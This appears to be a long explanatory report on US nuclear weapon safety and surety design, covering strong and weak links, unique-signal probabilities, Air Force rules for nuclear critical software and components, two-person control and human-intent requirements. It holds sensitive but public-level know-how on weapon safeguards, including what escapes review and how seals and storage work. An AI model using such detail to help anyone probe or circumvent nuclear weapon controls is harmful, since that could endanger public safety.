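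The larger dispute is about how close the first bomb came to detonating. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood in the way of a catastrophe, as KVPR (2013) reported when the document became public. By Jones's count, three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, went further in January 1963, when meeting notes record him attributing the escape to "the failure of two wires to cross." But engineers in an internal Sandia film, which Wellerstein also quotes, note that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that every switch but one operated.

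Both readings fit the facts. The pressure switches and the timer responded to a real fall, as their designers intended, so they hardly "failed." But they could not protect against an accident that resembled a drop. The bomb had only one barrier against that kind of accident, the ready-safe switch, and it was not a very good one. The engineers in the film mention some thirty incidents in which ready-safe switches had operated inadvertently in other weapons. None of these accounts gives the number of switches in service or how long they were in service, so nobody can use the thirty incidents to calculate a probability for Goldsboro.

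Older bombs depended less on switches because crews kept the fissile material apart from the conventional explosive until shortly before use, and without the fissile material there could be no nuclear yield. In the late 1950s the laboratories introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which contain both at all times. These needed less maintenance and suited bombers on alert, but they were always capable of detonating. Engineers at first assumed that accidents would disable them, for example because soldered joints would come apart or a short circuit would leave a dud. According to Donnell, an engineer at Sandia, later tests showed that damaged wiring, circuit boards and switches behaved unpredictably and could let electricity reach the charging circuits. The engineers concluded that hardware protects a weapon in an accident only if it was designed to do so. They also decided to assume that fire, crushing,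 shock and stray electricity could all occur in one accident, in the worst possible order.

The military took a long time to act on this. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts identified four weapon types that needed urgent attention, including the B28 and B53 bombs. The Department of Defense accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the National Security Archive reports that the same four weapon types remained a concern afterward.

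### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Designers now follow an approach the Department of Energy calls enhanced nuclear detonation safety, which rests on three principles, isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Donnell defines isolation as predictably separating parts of the weapon from energy that could operate them. Incompatibility means using energy or information that nothing will duplicate by accident. Inoperability means that parts of the weapon are predictably unable to function.

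Designers achieve isolation by placing the parts needed for a nuclear detonation inside an "exclusion region" surrounded by barriers that keep dangerous energy out. The barriers need an opening so that the weapon can still work, and a switch called a strong link keeps that opening closed until it receives the correct unique signal. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares the firing system of one missile warhead to a vault with two doors. One door is an electrical shutter and the other is a magnetic shutter, and each has its own strong link that opens it in response to its own unique signal. The warhead also has an accelerometer that closes its circuits only if the missile accelerates as it should during launch.

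Incompatibility keeps an accident from opening the strong link, since damaged equipment is very unlikely to produce the unique signal. Because every barrier leaks a little, designers also choose forms of electrical energy for other signals that are not commonly found in the aircraft or missile. They also have to specify which kinds of energy to keep out and how much leakage they can allow.

No barrier can withstand every fire, so designers also use inoperability. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early and irreversibly in a severe accident. It might rely on a material that melts at a known temperature. If the weak link fails while the strong link is still holding, the weapon cannot detonate even if the strong link fails later.

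Donnell calls the result "assured safety," meaning that isolation lasts until the weapon has become permanently inoperable. Designers only have to show that the parts will fail in the right order, and for this they can rely on melting points, conductivity and strength. They don't have to predict how hot a fire will get or how long it will burn, and no software has to detect the fire or respond to it.

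Sandia requires at least three independent safety subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones. They should be passive, meaning they protect the weapon without having to act. Engineers cannot establish the whole system's safety by testing, because such tests usually destroy the hardware and no number of them could cover every possible accident. They therefore base the case for safety on physics, a small number of critical features and strict control of manufacturing. A warhead that differs from its drawings in one of those features could be less safe than its designers believe.

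### Why a long pattern is unlikely to arise by chance

Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the signal to a route through a maze. The signal is a sequence of separate events, each with one of two values, A or B. In a typical strong link, steel teeth represent the correct order. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one position, and a single wrong event locks it in a safe condition.

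Suppose, for illustration, that the pattern has 20 events and that a damaged circuit produces A and B at random with equal probability. Each event has a one in two chance of being right, so the chance that all 20 are right is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Ten more events would reduce it to about one in a billion. Locking after one failed attempt is as important as the length of the pattern, because allowing 1,000 fresh attempts would raise the chance for 20 events to about one in a thousand.

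This calculation assumes that accidents are random, but Spray and Cooper insist they are not. The layout of a circuit board, the order of wires in a cable or the logic of a computer program can make some outputs much more likely than others. Suppose the damaged circuit produces A nine times out of ten. It would then generate a pattern of 20 As about 12 percent of the time, but any particular pattern of ten As and ten Bs only about once in 29 billion attempts, far less often than a random source would.

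An equal number of As and Bs is not enough, because a strictly alternating pattern also has ten of each, and a circuit that switches regularly back and forth could easily produce it. Designers therefore look for patterns in which neither repeating the last letter nor changing it is a good guess for the next one. They want a random source to be the worst case, so that any tendency in the damaged equipment makes the correct pattern less likely. Spray and Cooper claim this for a broad range of sources but not all. Cooper's later supplement, *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment*, sets out mathematical methods for assessing particular signals.

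The illustration also leaves out the device that generates the signal, because it covers only equipment that does not already contain the pattern. It does not cover deliberate acts either. The pattern is usually fixed and unclassified because its purpose is to prevent accidents, so other measures have to keep unauthorized people from sending it.

### Controlling energy and controlling information

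The Department of the Air Force's design manual, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023), describes two methods of controlling critical functions, the Energy Control Concept and the Information Control Concept. Section 2.2 describes the second only as the use of a unique signal, but the manual's prearming rules connect such signals with information control.

Energy control extends to equipment near the weapon, because any wire that carries enough power could cause an accident. The manual requires designers to isolate critical circuits, physically and electrically, from all others. The circuits that monitor and release the weapon may not share a connector with non-nuclear functions. Test currents must be no more than one-tenth of the highest level that is sure not to fire the most sensitive device. If the aircraft sends several signals over shared lines, the voltages and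 currents that run its logic must be below one-tenth of the level that would activate a critical function. These rules are hard to satisfy in an aircraft full of computers, since each has its own power and many connections.

Under information control, the strong link needs the right sequence of events to open, and power alone doesn't open it. A digital system can therefore carry the command even if engineers can't rely on it to withhold energy. If a damaged computer sends a burst of power or a stream of meaningless messages, the strong link either does not respond or locks. Spray and Cooper conclude that engineers do not have to design, analyze or test the communication channel for safe behavior in abnormal environments. Only the device that generates the signal and the strong link that receives it have to respond safely.

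This conclusion holds only if the channel contains no information about the pattern. It must relay each event separately, without storing the pattern in advance or collecting several events before passing them on. If a computer along the way held the whole pattern, a single fault could send it, and the one-in-a-million calculation would no longer apply. The Air Force's software manual limits how software may handle the signal.

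| | Energy Control Concept | Information Control Concept |
|---|---|---|
| What operates the function | Energy of the right kind and amount | The correct sequence of events |
| What safety depends on | Keeping that energy away from the weapon | The pattern, its source and the strong link |
| What evaluators assume about stray power | Other safeguards have kept it out | It may be at its worst-case level |
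| What a computer in the channel must not do | Let enough energy through | Hold or assemble the pattern |

Information control does not make the channel reliable, because a faulty computer can still keep a valid command from reaching the weapon. The weapon would then be safe but unusable when the president had ordered its use.

### One-point safety and the limits on unintended yield

Strong links block the normal electrical route to a detonation, but they cannot stop a bullet or a crash from setting off the conventional explosive directly. To produce a nuclear yield, the explosive normally has to detonate at several points at almost the same moment, while an accident is more likely to set it off at one. The one-point safety criterion, introduced earlier, covers a detonation at one point by limiting the chance of a yield above 4 pounds of TNT to one in a million. The Department of Energy's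 current surety order also requires a weapon to meet this limit without relying on a safing device, so the safety has to come from the shape and materials of the explosive and the fissile core.

Wellerstein points out that one-point safety, which people sometimes cite as a reason not to worry about Goldsboro, is irrelevant there because the firing signal would have started the normal sequence and set off the explosive as designed. The criterion also does not cover an accident that sets off the explosive at several points. Donnell wrote in 2011 that no design requirement existed for that case in abnormal environments, although designers had to evaluate it. The Department of Energy's 2026 order still lists "multipoint safety" among the improvements for researchers to pursue.

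The Air Force's Table 3.2 limits the probability of an unintended yield, again meaning more than 4 pounds of TNT equivalent. Table 3.1 covers false commands from the delivery system. Each limit in Table 3.2 applies only while certain signals or conditions are absent:

| Probability of a nuclear yield must be below | Unit | In the absence of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁹ | Per weapon over the stockpile lifetime | The unique prearming, environmental or trajectory inputs |
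| 1 in 10⁴ | Per event, meaning a prearm command followed by deliberate launch or release | The arming signal |
| 1 in 10⁶ | Per weapon during exposure to abnormal environments | The unique prearming or environmental inputs |

These limits are close to those in the Department of Defense's manual, except that Table 3.2 has no separate figure for a prearmed bomb that could endanger its own aircraft. They are also somewhat stricter than the goal officials set in the late 1960s, which was no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accidental nuclear detonation across a stockpile of 10,000 or more weapons. For 10,000 weapons, that is one in ten billion per weapon per year, or three in a billion over 30 years. A weapon with a 30-year service life that just meets today's limit has a third of that risk in normal environments.

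The accident record cannot confirm figures this small. Donnell counts 32 US nuclear weapons accidents, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. If every accident had the same chance of producing one, this record would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance is below about 9 percent. That bound is roughly 90,000 times the current limit of one in a million for abnormal environments. The record is reassuring, but the evidence that a weapon meets the limit has to come from its design.

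### Codes and digital parts

A permissive action link, the coded lock used for authorization, protects the weapon against unauthorized people rather than accidents. The strong link operates afterwards, when the crew prearms the weapon. The lock's code must be kept from unauthorized people, whereas a strong link works equally well if its pattern is public.

Modern warheads can also contain digital parts, which fail less predictably than a piece of metal that melts. The Department of Energy protects them through digital assurance, the practices and controls that ensure digital technology meets its functional, performance and security requirements and that protect it against compromise or subversion, from inside or outside. The general surety order lists software, processors, memory, programmable chips and communication buses among its examples of digital technology. The definition also covers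 digital technology used to design, produce or test weapons, so a warhead with no processor could still depend on digital assurance during its manufacture.

The use-control order that the Department of Energy approved in August 2026 sets the main requirements. The department and its contractors must:

- establish digital assurance programs that help maintain control of weapons throughout their life;
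- protect cybersecurity in design, sourcing, coding, procurement, production and maintenance;
- guard the supply chain against parts with malicious content that could override or weaken use control;
- assess whether anyone has subverted or corrupted weapon systems, including their components and codes;
- evaluate digital controls and codes against existing and emerging threats.

The general surety order also requires contractors to keep checking that digital components in the stockpile meet their requirements. The order that the Department of Energy issued in May 2024, and has since replaced, contained nearly the same list of duties. The additions include a requirement to plan, where applicable, for degraded use-control measures.

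The orders are slightly unclear about the status of digital assurance. One paragraph of the 2026 use-control order lists it as a fourth part of surety, alongside safety, security and use control, but the order's definition of surety includes only the other three. Neither 2026 order gives a numerical limit for digital failures in its public text. An engineer can point to a melting temperature to argue that a weak link will fail in a fire. For a chip or a program, the argument depends much more on evidence about its designers, origin and testing.

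### What the barriers cannot detect

A strong link opens when it receives the correct pattern of events, whether the sender is a crew carrying out a valid order, a crew acting without one or a faulty machine that produces the pattern by accident. Weak links make no difference in these cases because there is no fire. The sensors that check for launch or release offer little protection either, since a missile accelerates the same way whatever the reason for its launch. A permissive action link can stop someone who lacks the code, but not someone who has it and wants to misuse it.

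The limits in Table 3.2 apply only while the relevant signals are absent, so they do not cover these cases. Spray and Cooper describe the unique signal as an "unambiguous communication of intent," but it is reliable evidence of intent only if nothing except a person's deliberate decision can make its source send it. That depends on the consent switches, the codes, the crew and any software that connects them. If a program sent the correct pattern without a human decision, the strong link would open as designed.

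## How software and parts are designated critical

Because a strong link cannot check who sent a pattern, the Air Force has to find every program and part that could send a command to a weapon without a human decision, or help someone do so. It uses two designations. Nuclear critical software can start or alter a Critical Signal or stop a Safing Command. A critical component is a part, which may itself be software, that could contribute to wrongful use of a weapon if someone tampered with it. Independent reviewers examine the code of nuclear critical software, while critical components mostly need locks, seals and a rule that nobody may be alone with them. A missile's guidance set could need both code review for its software and physical protection for its hardware.

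### What counts as software

The U.S. Air Force software manual defines software to include ordinary programs as well as scripts, external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect what the weapon system does. Suppose a program reads a temperature limit of 50 degrees from a separate file and sounds an alarm when a storage room reaches that limit. Changing the limit to 500 disables the alarm without altering the program, so a reviewer who examined only the program would miss the change.

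The manual also treats field-programmable gate arrays and application-specific integrated circuits as software. It acknowledges that these chips are hardware but includes them because they share many of software's development techniques, threats and safety concerns. To configure a field-programmable gate array, engineers write a design in a special language, and a tool translates it into a pattern of connections inside the chip. Engineers design an application-specific integrated circuit in much the same way, but the factory fixes its logic permanently. The manual's general rule covers the product of "any technology involving automatic translation from a design language to an operational format," wording that will matter for trained models.

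The manual's criteria cover only some of the software on a base. They apply to programs and chips that handle data for readying a weapon, monitoring it or making it safe. They also apply to programs written specially to control essential facility systems, which are equipment in a building that directly affects the surety standards. The criteria cover software that tests the connection to a warhead, or checks critical parts before installation, because faulty test equipment could damage those parts or generate a signal of its own. They also cover software that only exchanges data with any of these programs, mainly so that engineers retest the connection after a change.

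Much of this software is not nuclear critical. To find out which of it is, engineers have to follow the signals.

### Tracing a signal from a person to the weapon

The job falls to the system program office, the Air Force organization that manages a weapon system's development and upkeep. Its analysis of Critical Signals has four parts:

1. It traces each signal from human intent, such as a crew member's action on a consent switch, to the critical function that the signal activates.
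2. It lists every component between the two.
3. It describes the effect that each component could have on the signal.
4. It describes how the design protects the signal.

The signal may change form several times along its path. Inside a computer it may be a stored value or a request from one program to another, and between computers it is often a message on a shared digital line. According to the manual, software on this path can harm safety either by creating or passing on an unauthorized signal, which bypasses human intent, or by not sending a Safing Command, which fails to carry out human intent. Losing a valid command to prearm or launch is a reliability failure, which the manual does not generally count as a safety problem.

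A component on the path has an "impact" on a Critical Signal if it meets either of these conditions:

- its designers gave it the ability to interpret the signal, so that it can distinguish a prearm command from other data;
- it can alter the signal in a way that would wrongly activate a critical function or keep the system from returning to a safe state.

The condition about alteration does not apply if the receiver can verify that the signal is intact and valid. Under the manual, the receiver should also be able to verify the source. Any software component that affects or can prevent the transmission of a Safing Command is nuclear critical.

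The table applies the test to a prearm command on an invented and much simplified aircraft:

| Component | Can it interpret the command? | Can it alter the command harmfully? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads the crew's switches and creates the command | Yes | Yes | Nuclear critical |
| Relay that forwards the command without protection | No | Yes | Nuclear critical |
| Converter that forwards the command in encrypted form | No | No, because the receiver would reject a changed message | No impact |
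| Program that checks the command and starts prearming | Yes | Yes | Nuclear critical |
| Display that receives only a report of the weapon's state | No | No | Not nuclear critical, but the criteria still cover it as monitoring software |

The relay and the converter do nearly the same job and differ only in how the designers protected the message. A program office can therefore reduce the amount of nuclear critical software through its design choices. The manual encourages this by telling offices to minimize likely updates to components that affect Critical Signals.

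A maintenance recorder that decoded prearm commands to log them would meet the condition about interpretation, even if it could not send or change anything. The manual doesn't give a reason for this, but a program that can recognize a command contains much of the information needed to produce one. In the manual's wording, the condition covers only a "designed ability" to assign meaning, so a program that acquired such an ability by accident would have to come under the condition about alteration instead.

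The office includes its analysis in both the statement that notifies certifiers of a new system or a change and the evaluation that documents compliance. The Air Force Safety Center's nuclear branch then decides which requirements apply. If the office leaves a component off its list, nobody will apply the test to that component unless a reviewer notices the omission.

### The converter example and its limits

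The converter in the table is an example from the manual. It changes a prearm signal from one digital form to another. It can't interpret the data, and a mechanism "such as encryption" protects the signal. According to the manual, the converter therefore can't meaningfully alter the signal and has no safety impact on it.

A calculation shows why this is reasonable. Suppose the sender attaches a 64-bit check value, calculated from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If a fault in the converter scrambled the message and the check value at random, the result would pass about once in 2⁶⁴ (18 billion billion) attempts, far below any limit in the Air Force's probability tables. Encryption hides a message's contents, while the check value reveals changes, so the example is sound only together with the general rule that the receiver must be able to verify integrity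 and validity.

Encryption also moves the problem to the programs that encrypt or decrypt the signal. These programs can do what the converter can't, and the manual advises offices to treat encryption and decryption technology as part of the Critical Signal path. The benefit is that only a few small programs at the ends of the path, and not the equipment between them, need the closest scrutiny.

The example covers only a prearm signal, and a Safing Command is harder to protect. A converter that stops working cannot prearm a weapon, but it can keep even an encrypted Safing Command from arriving. The manual defines software that can prevent the transmission of a Safing Command as nuclear critical. Read literally, this definition covers almost every relay on the only route for such commands. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because the manual places specially developed relays for Safing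 Commands under the less strict of the two independent reviews. Designers can avoid much of the difficulty by adding a small device that deactivates the critical functions whenever regular messages stop arriving, so that a broken converter leaves the weapon safe.

Some rules still apply to a converter with no impact. If a developer wrote its software specially for the weapon system, the software needs the less strict independent review because the converter still carries a Critical Signal. If the program office buys an off-the-shelf component instead, it should use a protected supply chain.

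### Code that shares memory with critical software

Software can also come under the strictest review because of where it runs. A computer's memory holds programs and their data in numbered locations. If a program that draws a fuel gauge shares memory with one that handles prearm consent, a mistake in the fuel program could make it write a number to the wrong location and change the consent program or its data. The tracing exercise would miss the fuel program because it isn't on the path of any nuclear weapon signal.

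The manual requires the strictest review for all software that shares a memory partition, unpartitioned memory or a programmable chip with nuclear critical software that has an impact on a Critical Signal. This can add a lot of work. If 2,000 lines of nuclear critical code share a partition with 98,000 lines of other code, reviewers have to examine all 100,000 lines, which is 50 times the amount of critical code.

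Designers can avoid this by putting critical and ordinary software on different single-core processors. They can also use an operating system that strictly enforces "spatial partitioning," so that each program can reach only its own area of memory. The cores of a multicore processor generally share main memory and the cache, a small, fast store for data in use, so running the software on separate cores isn't enough by itself. The manual requires further partitioning for these processors, in time as well as in space.

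The Air Force judges software as a whole rather than certifying nuclear critical components one at a time, because programs can interfere with each other. A component that is harmless alone may be unsafe when it shares a processor or memory partition with others.

Equipment that stores or delivers software can also need protection. The Air Force uses the term "Critical Software," without "nuclear," for applications and associated data that, without proper protection, could cause an unauthorized or mishandled Critical Signal. When this software leaves the weapon system's immediate control, developers must protect it with encryption, digital signatures or similar methods. If they don't, any system that could modify it in transit may also need the strictest review.

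### What makes a part critical

The rules for parts come from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the parent instruction for both the design manual and the software manual. It defines a component as critical if bypassing, activating or tampering with it could cause or contribute to authorizing, prearming or arming a nuclear weapon, launching an aircraft or missile carrying one, or using one against anything other than an authorized target. The definition covers both deliberate and accidental results.

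The test for software depends on what a component can do to a signal, but a part can be critical because of what a person could do to it. A mechanical switch cannot interpret anything, but it could be a critical component if bypassing it removed a barrier to prearming. The current design manual no longer lists targeting as a separate critical function, but the test for parts refers to targets, so a part that could send a weapon to the wrong place is still a critical component.

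The definition does not mention releasing a bomb from an aircraft. Read literally, it would leave out a part whose only role was to hold a bomb in place. This is probably a drafting error, because the instruction's opening paragraph lists releasing among the functions that the program protects, and the older rules were broader. The U.S. Air Force's 1993 instruction *Critical Components* warned that misuse of these parts could activate a critical function "or could otherwise degrade nuclear surety."

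Thousands of wires and connectors could "contribute to" a wrongful launch, so the definition is too broad to identify critical parts by itself, and officials have to designate them individually. Under the current instruction, program managers recommend parts to the Safety Center. The Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group, which also judges whether a system meets the surety standards, designates critical components and reviews any that the Safety Center has designated. The National Security Agency, which supplies codes and coding equipment, may request the designation for its own products.

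In 1993 the surety group's predecessor could only recommend which parts to designate as critical, and the Air Staff, the service's headquarters in Washington, approved or rejected the recommendations. The group now designates critical parts itself. This probably shortens the process, and it leaves the decision with people who have studied the particular weapon system.

Many more items need nuclear safety design certification than are designated critical components. Equipment for lifting or moving a weapon needs certification because it could drop or damage the weapon, but a hoist, for example, would not ordinarily help anyone arm or launch it. The Air Force can therefore reserve its most demanding controls for critical components.

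### From critical component to certified critical component

Designation applies to a type of part, but certification also depends on the history of each individual part. Before maintainers install a critical component, they must show that it works as its certified design requires and that they have dealt with all credible threats to it. The Air Force calls this check OPCERT, and a part that has passed it is a certified critical component.

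The instruction distinguishes OPCERT, the check on a part, from "operational certification," which concerns whether a unit and its people are ready for the nuclear mission. But its glossary defines a certified critical component as one that has completed "operational certification," and the context makes clear that the term there means OPCERT.

A part can lose its certified status even if nobody finds damage or evidence of sabotage. If someone has stored it improperly, the Air Force must decertify it unless an investigation positively rules out tampering. Connecting it to uncertified equipment has the same effect. Maintainers must also repeat OPCERT whenever they lose two-person control of a part.

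### Two-person control

The main protection for a certified critical component is the two-person concept, under which nobody may be alone with the part. Any area that contains one is a "no-lone zone." Each team member must belong to a program that continually checks the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. Each must also complete nuclear surety training, including a closed-book test with a pass mark of 80 percent, and repeat it every 15 months. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team.

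A violation occurs when someone has the opportunity to tamper, even if they touch nothing. The instruction defines opportunity as having the necessary time and physical proximity. Briefly losing sight of a colleague isn't a violation if the colleague could not have done any harm. The instruction gives the example of someone who enters a lavatory inside a no-lone zone while at least two others remain outside, provided that the lavatory gives no access to the weapon or its critical components.

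The control may last from a part's production until its destruction, or only for some of that time. If an operational code that nobody can overwrite passes through a coded device, staff must keep the device under two-person control or in approved storage. If a device has no decertification procedure, two-person control continues until new codes have replaced all the embedded ones.

This system works best for physical objects. Two people can watch a box, but they can't see whether the program inside it has changed. The definition of opportunity refers to physical proximity, so it doesn't cover someone who alters the program over a network. Signatures and encryption have to protect software the way witnesses protect hardware. A two-person team helps only if its members can check that the program is the approved one.

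### Seals, storage and transport

When no team is present, the Air Force relies on barriers that reveal an intrusion. Tamper detection indicators show whether someone has activated or opened a component. The National Security Agency develops them, and the Safety Center certifies each design. Evidence of tampering must be visible to the naked eye or detectable with special equipment. Only two-person teams may install seals, and the people who store and account for the seals may not install them. Simpler wire seals are acceptable only inside no-lone zones.

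An indicator reveals tampering but does not stop it. The instruction therefore doesn't allow indicators to replace two-person control of components that have held a code that can't be overwritten. Someone who learned the code would still know it after the broken seal was discovered.

Staff may store a certified component without a team present only if they protect it with tamper detection indicators or lock it in an approved vault or container inside a no-lone zone. The vault or container needs locks that no one can open alone and alarms that report to a continuously staffed post. A decertified component needs only the storage that its security classification requires. For some components, the surety group also requires "split handling" or "split knowledge," which divides access or information so that no one person has all of it.

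The Air Force transports operationally certified components through the Department of Defense's courier service, with a two-person team or approved indicators to protect their status. The 1993 instruction introduced the courier service as an option. Labels identify critical components, but staff cover the labels when a part is not certified for use. Staff must not mark the outside of a building, aircraft or area to show that it contains critical components, because an intruder could also read the marking.

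### What the Air Force leaves out

The published exclusions rest on different arguments, some stronger than others.

The manual excludes aircraft mission-planning software because a crew member's entry of the targeting data supplies the human intent. This reasoning is convincing on intent, since the planning program cannot authorize, prearm or release anything, but it is weaker on accuracy. A person who copies wrong coordinates from the program intends to enter them but does not intend the mistake. The exclusion also doesn't distinguish between typing in one target and loading a prepared file with hundreds of values that nobody has read. As the crew relies more on the file, their action becomes weaker evidence that they meant each value in it.

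The parent instruction has a similar rule for targeting data that arrive through national command channels. For safety design, the data count as valid on receipt, and the weapon system must then protect them as critical data. In both cases, surety begins when the data enter the weapon system, and other organizations are responsible for whether the target is correct. This division of labor is reasonable as long as somebody checks the planning program's output. The exclusion applies to planning software for aircraft but not for missiles.

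**Commercial software in facility systems.** The manual excludes software for essential facility systems on any of three grounds:

- The software is built into a commercial component, is the same in every identical component, and cannot be modified without the manufacturer's authorization. The facility must use the component as its designers intended.
- Some version of the software has been on the market for five years or more, under a commercial or common open-source license. The facility must use it as its designers intended, and the program office should analyze its suitability.
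- The Safety Center determines that a failure of the software cannot harm safety under the surety standards, because other features protect the facility system.

The manual gives a reason only for the last of these grounds, which is also the most convincing. If a mechanical brake will hold a hoist whatever its controller does, a controller fault cannot drop the weapon. The other grounds seem to rely on wide use. When many customers run a program, they have probably already found its common faults, and a saboteur would find it hard to target one military building through such a widely sold product.

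However, five years of use is fairly weak evidence about rare faults. If 1,000 hoists ran the same program for five years without a dangerous failure, that would show with 95 percent confidence that such failures happen less often than about once in 1,700 hoist-years. This figure assumes that the program stayed the same and that customers reported every failure. But the manual allows the five years to include different versions, so a release from last month could qualify on the record of much older code. The risk is tolerable mainly because the exclusion is limited to facilities and does not apply to software in a cockpit, missile or launch center.

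**National Security Agency software.** The agency certifies software that it has produced, maintained and qualified for its own equipment, including keys, codes and algorithms. According to the parent instruction, this certification is equal to the Air Force's, so a second one is unnecessary. The instruction doesn't set out the agency's criteria, so outside readers can't check the claim. The agency is an obvious authority on whether codes are secure, but it is less clear whether its reviewers look equally hard for faults that might send an accidental signal. Under the software manual, Air Force programs must still check data at the bit level when it comes from equipment that the service has not certified.

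Similar reasoning applies to software that the Department of Energy produces, maintains and qualifies for its own equipment. The department is responsible for the warhead, so a second certification by the Air Force would duplicate its work and blur that responsibility.

For both agencies, the exclusion holds only while the software runs under the conditions in which the agency qualified it. These include the physical environment, the processor's type and speed, the operating system and the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions. The restriction is sensible because a different compiler can produce different instructions from the same program, and a faster processor can change the order in which two events finish. If Department of Energy software performs nuclear functions on hardware that the Air Force maintains and qualifies, the program office must start the Air Force's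 own certification process.

The U.S. Air Force design manual has a parallel rule for hardware. Under this rule, certain items count as already certified as long as they remain in their original condition and are used in the intended environment according to approved instructions. Changes to an item's software, among other things, need the Safety Center's approval if they could affect the item, so an update can bring it back under review.

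### A different meaning in the supply-chain rules

The Department of Defense also uses the term "critical component" in DoD Instruction 5200.44, its rule for protecting important systems against malicious or compromised parts. There it means any information and communications hardware, software or firmware that delivers or protects a function essential to the system's mission, or that could expose that function to attack. The main worry is that the system will fail to do its job.

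The Air Force's nuclear rules are meant to prevent a weapon from being used wrongly, so a part can be critical under the supply-chain rule but not under the nuclear rules. For example, if a supplier had corrupted the computer that controls a bomber's engines, the aircraft might not reach its target, so the computer would probably be critical under the supply-chain rule. It is not a critical component in the nuclear sense if it runs separately from the weapon controls and cannot help anyone prearm or release a bomb. A mechanical consent switch might be critical only under the nuclear rules, because it contains no information technology but could be an important barrier. A missile guidance set would probably be critical under both.

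Parts called critical under different rules therefore get different protection. Under the supply-chain rule, program offices examine suppliers, control purchases and test for hidden changes, but the rule alone does not create a no-lone zone or require OPCERT. Two-person control that begins when a part reaches the Air Force cannot show what happened to it in the factory. A contractor who calls a part a "critical component" needs to say which rule applies.

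### The Navy and the limits of the public record

The Air Force's tests do not bind the Navy, whose submarines carry Trident ballistic missiles. The 2024 instruction leaves each service to set its own design and evaluation criteria. NPFC's *Nuclear Weapons Systems, Safety, Design, and Evaluation Criteria for* (1993), a Navy handbook that a commercial catalogue of standards now lists as inactive, covers nuclear weapon systems for which the Naval Air Systems Command was responsible. That command deals with naval aviation, and a separate office, Strategic Systems Programs, manages Trident, so the handbook does not show how the Navy designates software or parts in its missiles.

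The four surety standards and the Department of Defense's numerical limits for warheads apply to Trident. But the Air Force manual is not evidence that the Navy uses the same test for a signal converter, the same rule on shared memory or the same exclusion for planning software.

The Air Force publishes its criteria for designating components as critical, but not most of the results. It identifies its critical components in the Master Nuclear Certification List, which it keeps on a military website, and refers readers to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center for access. The published rules mention a few examples, such as the guidance sets of Minuteman missiles and the components that hold missile codes. The Critical Signal analysis for each weapon system goes to the certifiers. An outside reader can apply the published test to an imagined component, as in the table above, but can't check how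 the Air Force applied it to a real one.

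## What software may and may not do in a critical function

The Air Force criteria do not bar software from any critical function. A program may carry, check or block a command to prearm, launch or release a weapon. Under one clause, it may also send the final signal. But the command must originate with a person.

| Action | May software do it? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start prearming, launch or release without a person's action | No | None |
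| Carry a command | Yes | The software must check its content and the state of the system |
| Refuse to pass on a command | Yes, and sometimes it must | A precondition is missing |
| Assemble the prearm unique signal | Yes | An operator must act first |
| Send the final launch or release signal | Yes | People must already have given two separate affirmations |
| Cancel a command | It must | A person withdraws consent |
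| Make the weapon safe unprompted | It must | The software detects certain faults or changes |

Prearm consent on some aircraft comes closest to being a function closed to software. For weapons that don't use MIL-STD-1760, the military's standard electrical interface, the U.S. Air Force design manual requires a hardwired control, which software can't replace, to interrupt power to the circuit that operates the strong link.

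### Commands begin with a person

Section 8.11 of the U.S. Air Force software manual states that all Critical Signals originate with human intent. As an example of a design to avoid, it describes a system that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator activates a switch. In such a system, a distracted or incapacitated crew would count as having consented.

The opening statement is less binding than it sounds. The manual marks its firm requirements with "shall" and a code for the level of official who may waive them. The statement has neither, and the warning about automatic prearming uses "should." The binding rules are narrower. One, in the design manual, requires the prearm signal to come only from human intent, and others govern the final signal and the prearm pattern.

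Arming and navigation validation also fit the statement awkwardly. Both are Critical Signals, but they happen automatically after the weapon has left the aircraft or launcher. The sensible reading is that the human intent behind them comes from the earlier decision to launch or release. Automatic equipment can then complete or stop what people began. For example, if a software failure has compromised the recorded location of the target or the weapon, the software must invalidate the navigation information and inhibit arming.

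For launch and release, the manual requires "two distinct human affirmations" that an operator cannot give by accident. The two actions need not come from different people. It is the design manual that requires separate people, by having crew members on larger aircraft consent at physically separate controls.

Withdrawing consent takes only one action. The software must then cancel the earlier commands and return to its previous state quickly enough that the delay cannot allow an irreversible event. If a crew member operates a control by mistake once in 1,000 opportunities, and mistakes are independent, two mistaken affirmations would occur together about once in a million opportunities and a mistaken cancellation about once in 1,000. The design accepts many more mistaken cancellations to make mistaken commands much rarer.

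### Carrying and checking a command

The manual gives software a substantial role in checking commands. Before starting or passing on a Critical Signal, the responsible routine must verify the system's state and all the preconditions for the command. If the check fails, the software must notify the operator. It must also identify and report improper entries. A program can therefore stop a command that a person actually gave, for instance because an earlier step is missing.

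The lowest-level routines that start or pass on a Critical Signal must have no other purpose, which makes them easier to inspect. The software must check every bit of each incoming Critical Signal. It must also erase its record of the signal immediately after receiving and checking it, and again after sending it on, so that a later fault cannot reuse an old command left in memory. The software need not erase the Safing Command, because a leftover copy could only make the weapon safer.

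The manual also sets rules for how a program represents a command in memory. If a program stored consent as a single bit, with 0 for no and 1 for yes, one memory fault could turn a refusal into consent. The manual therefore requires complex patterns that differ from one another in as many places as possible, so that two flipped bits never turn one valid value into another. If two 32-bit patterns differ in 16 places, 16 particular bits must flip to change one into the other. The patterns must not be exact opposites, presumably because a fault that inverted every bit would then produce a valid command.

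### Handling the prearm signal

The strictest limits apply to the unique signal for prearming, the pattern that opens the strong link. The source code and configuration files may not contain the pattern in directly usable form, and the software may assemble it only as a result of operator action. After sending the pattern, the software must write an unrelated value over every memory location that held it. For ground-launched missiles, the design manual also forbids storing the authorization and launch signals in directly usable form anywhere in the weapon system.

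These rules protect the calculation behind the strong link, which holds only if the equipment sending the pattern doesn't already contain it.

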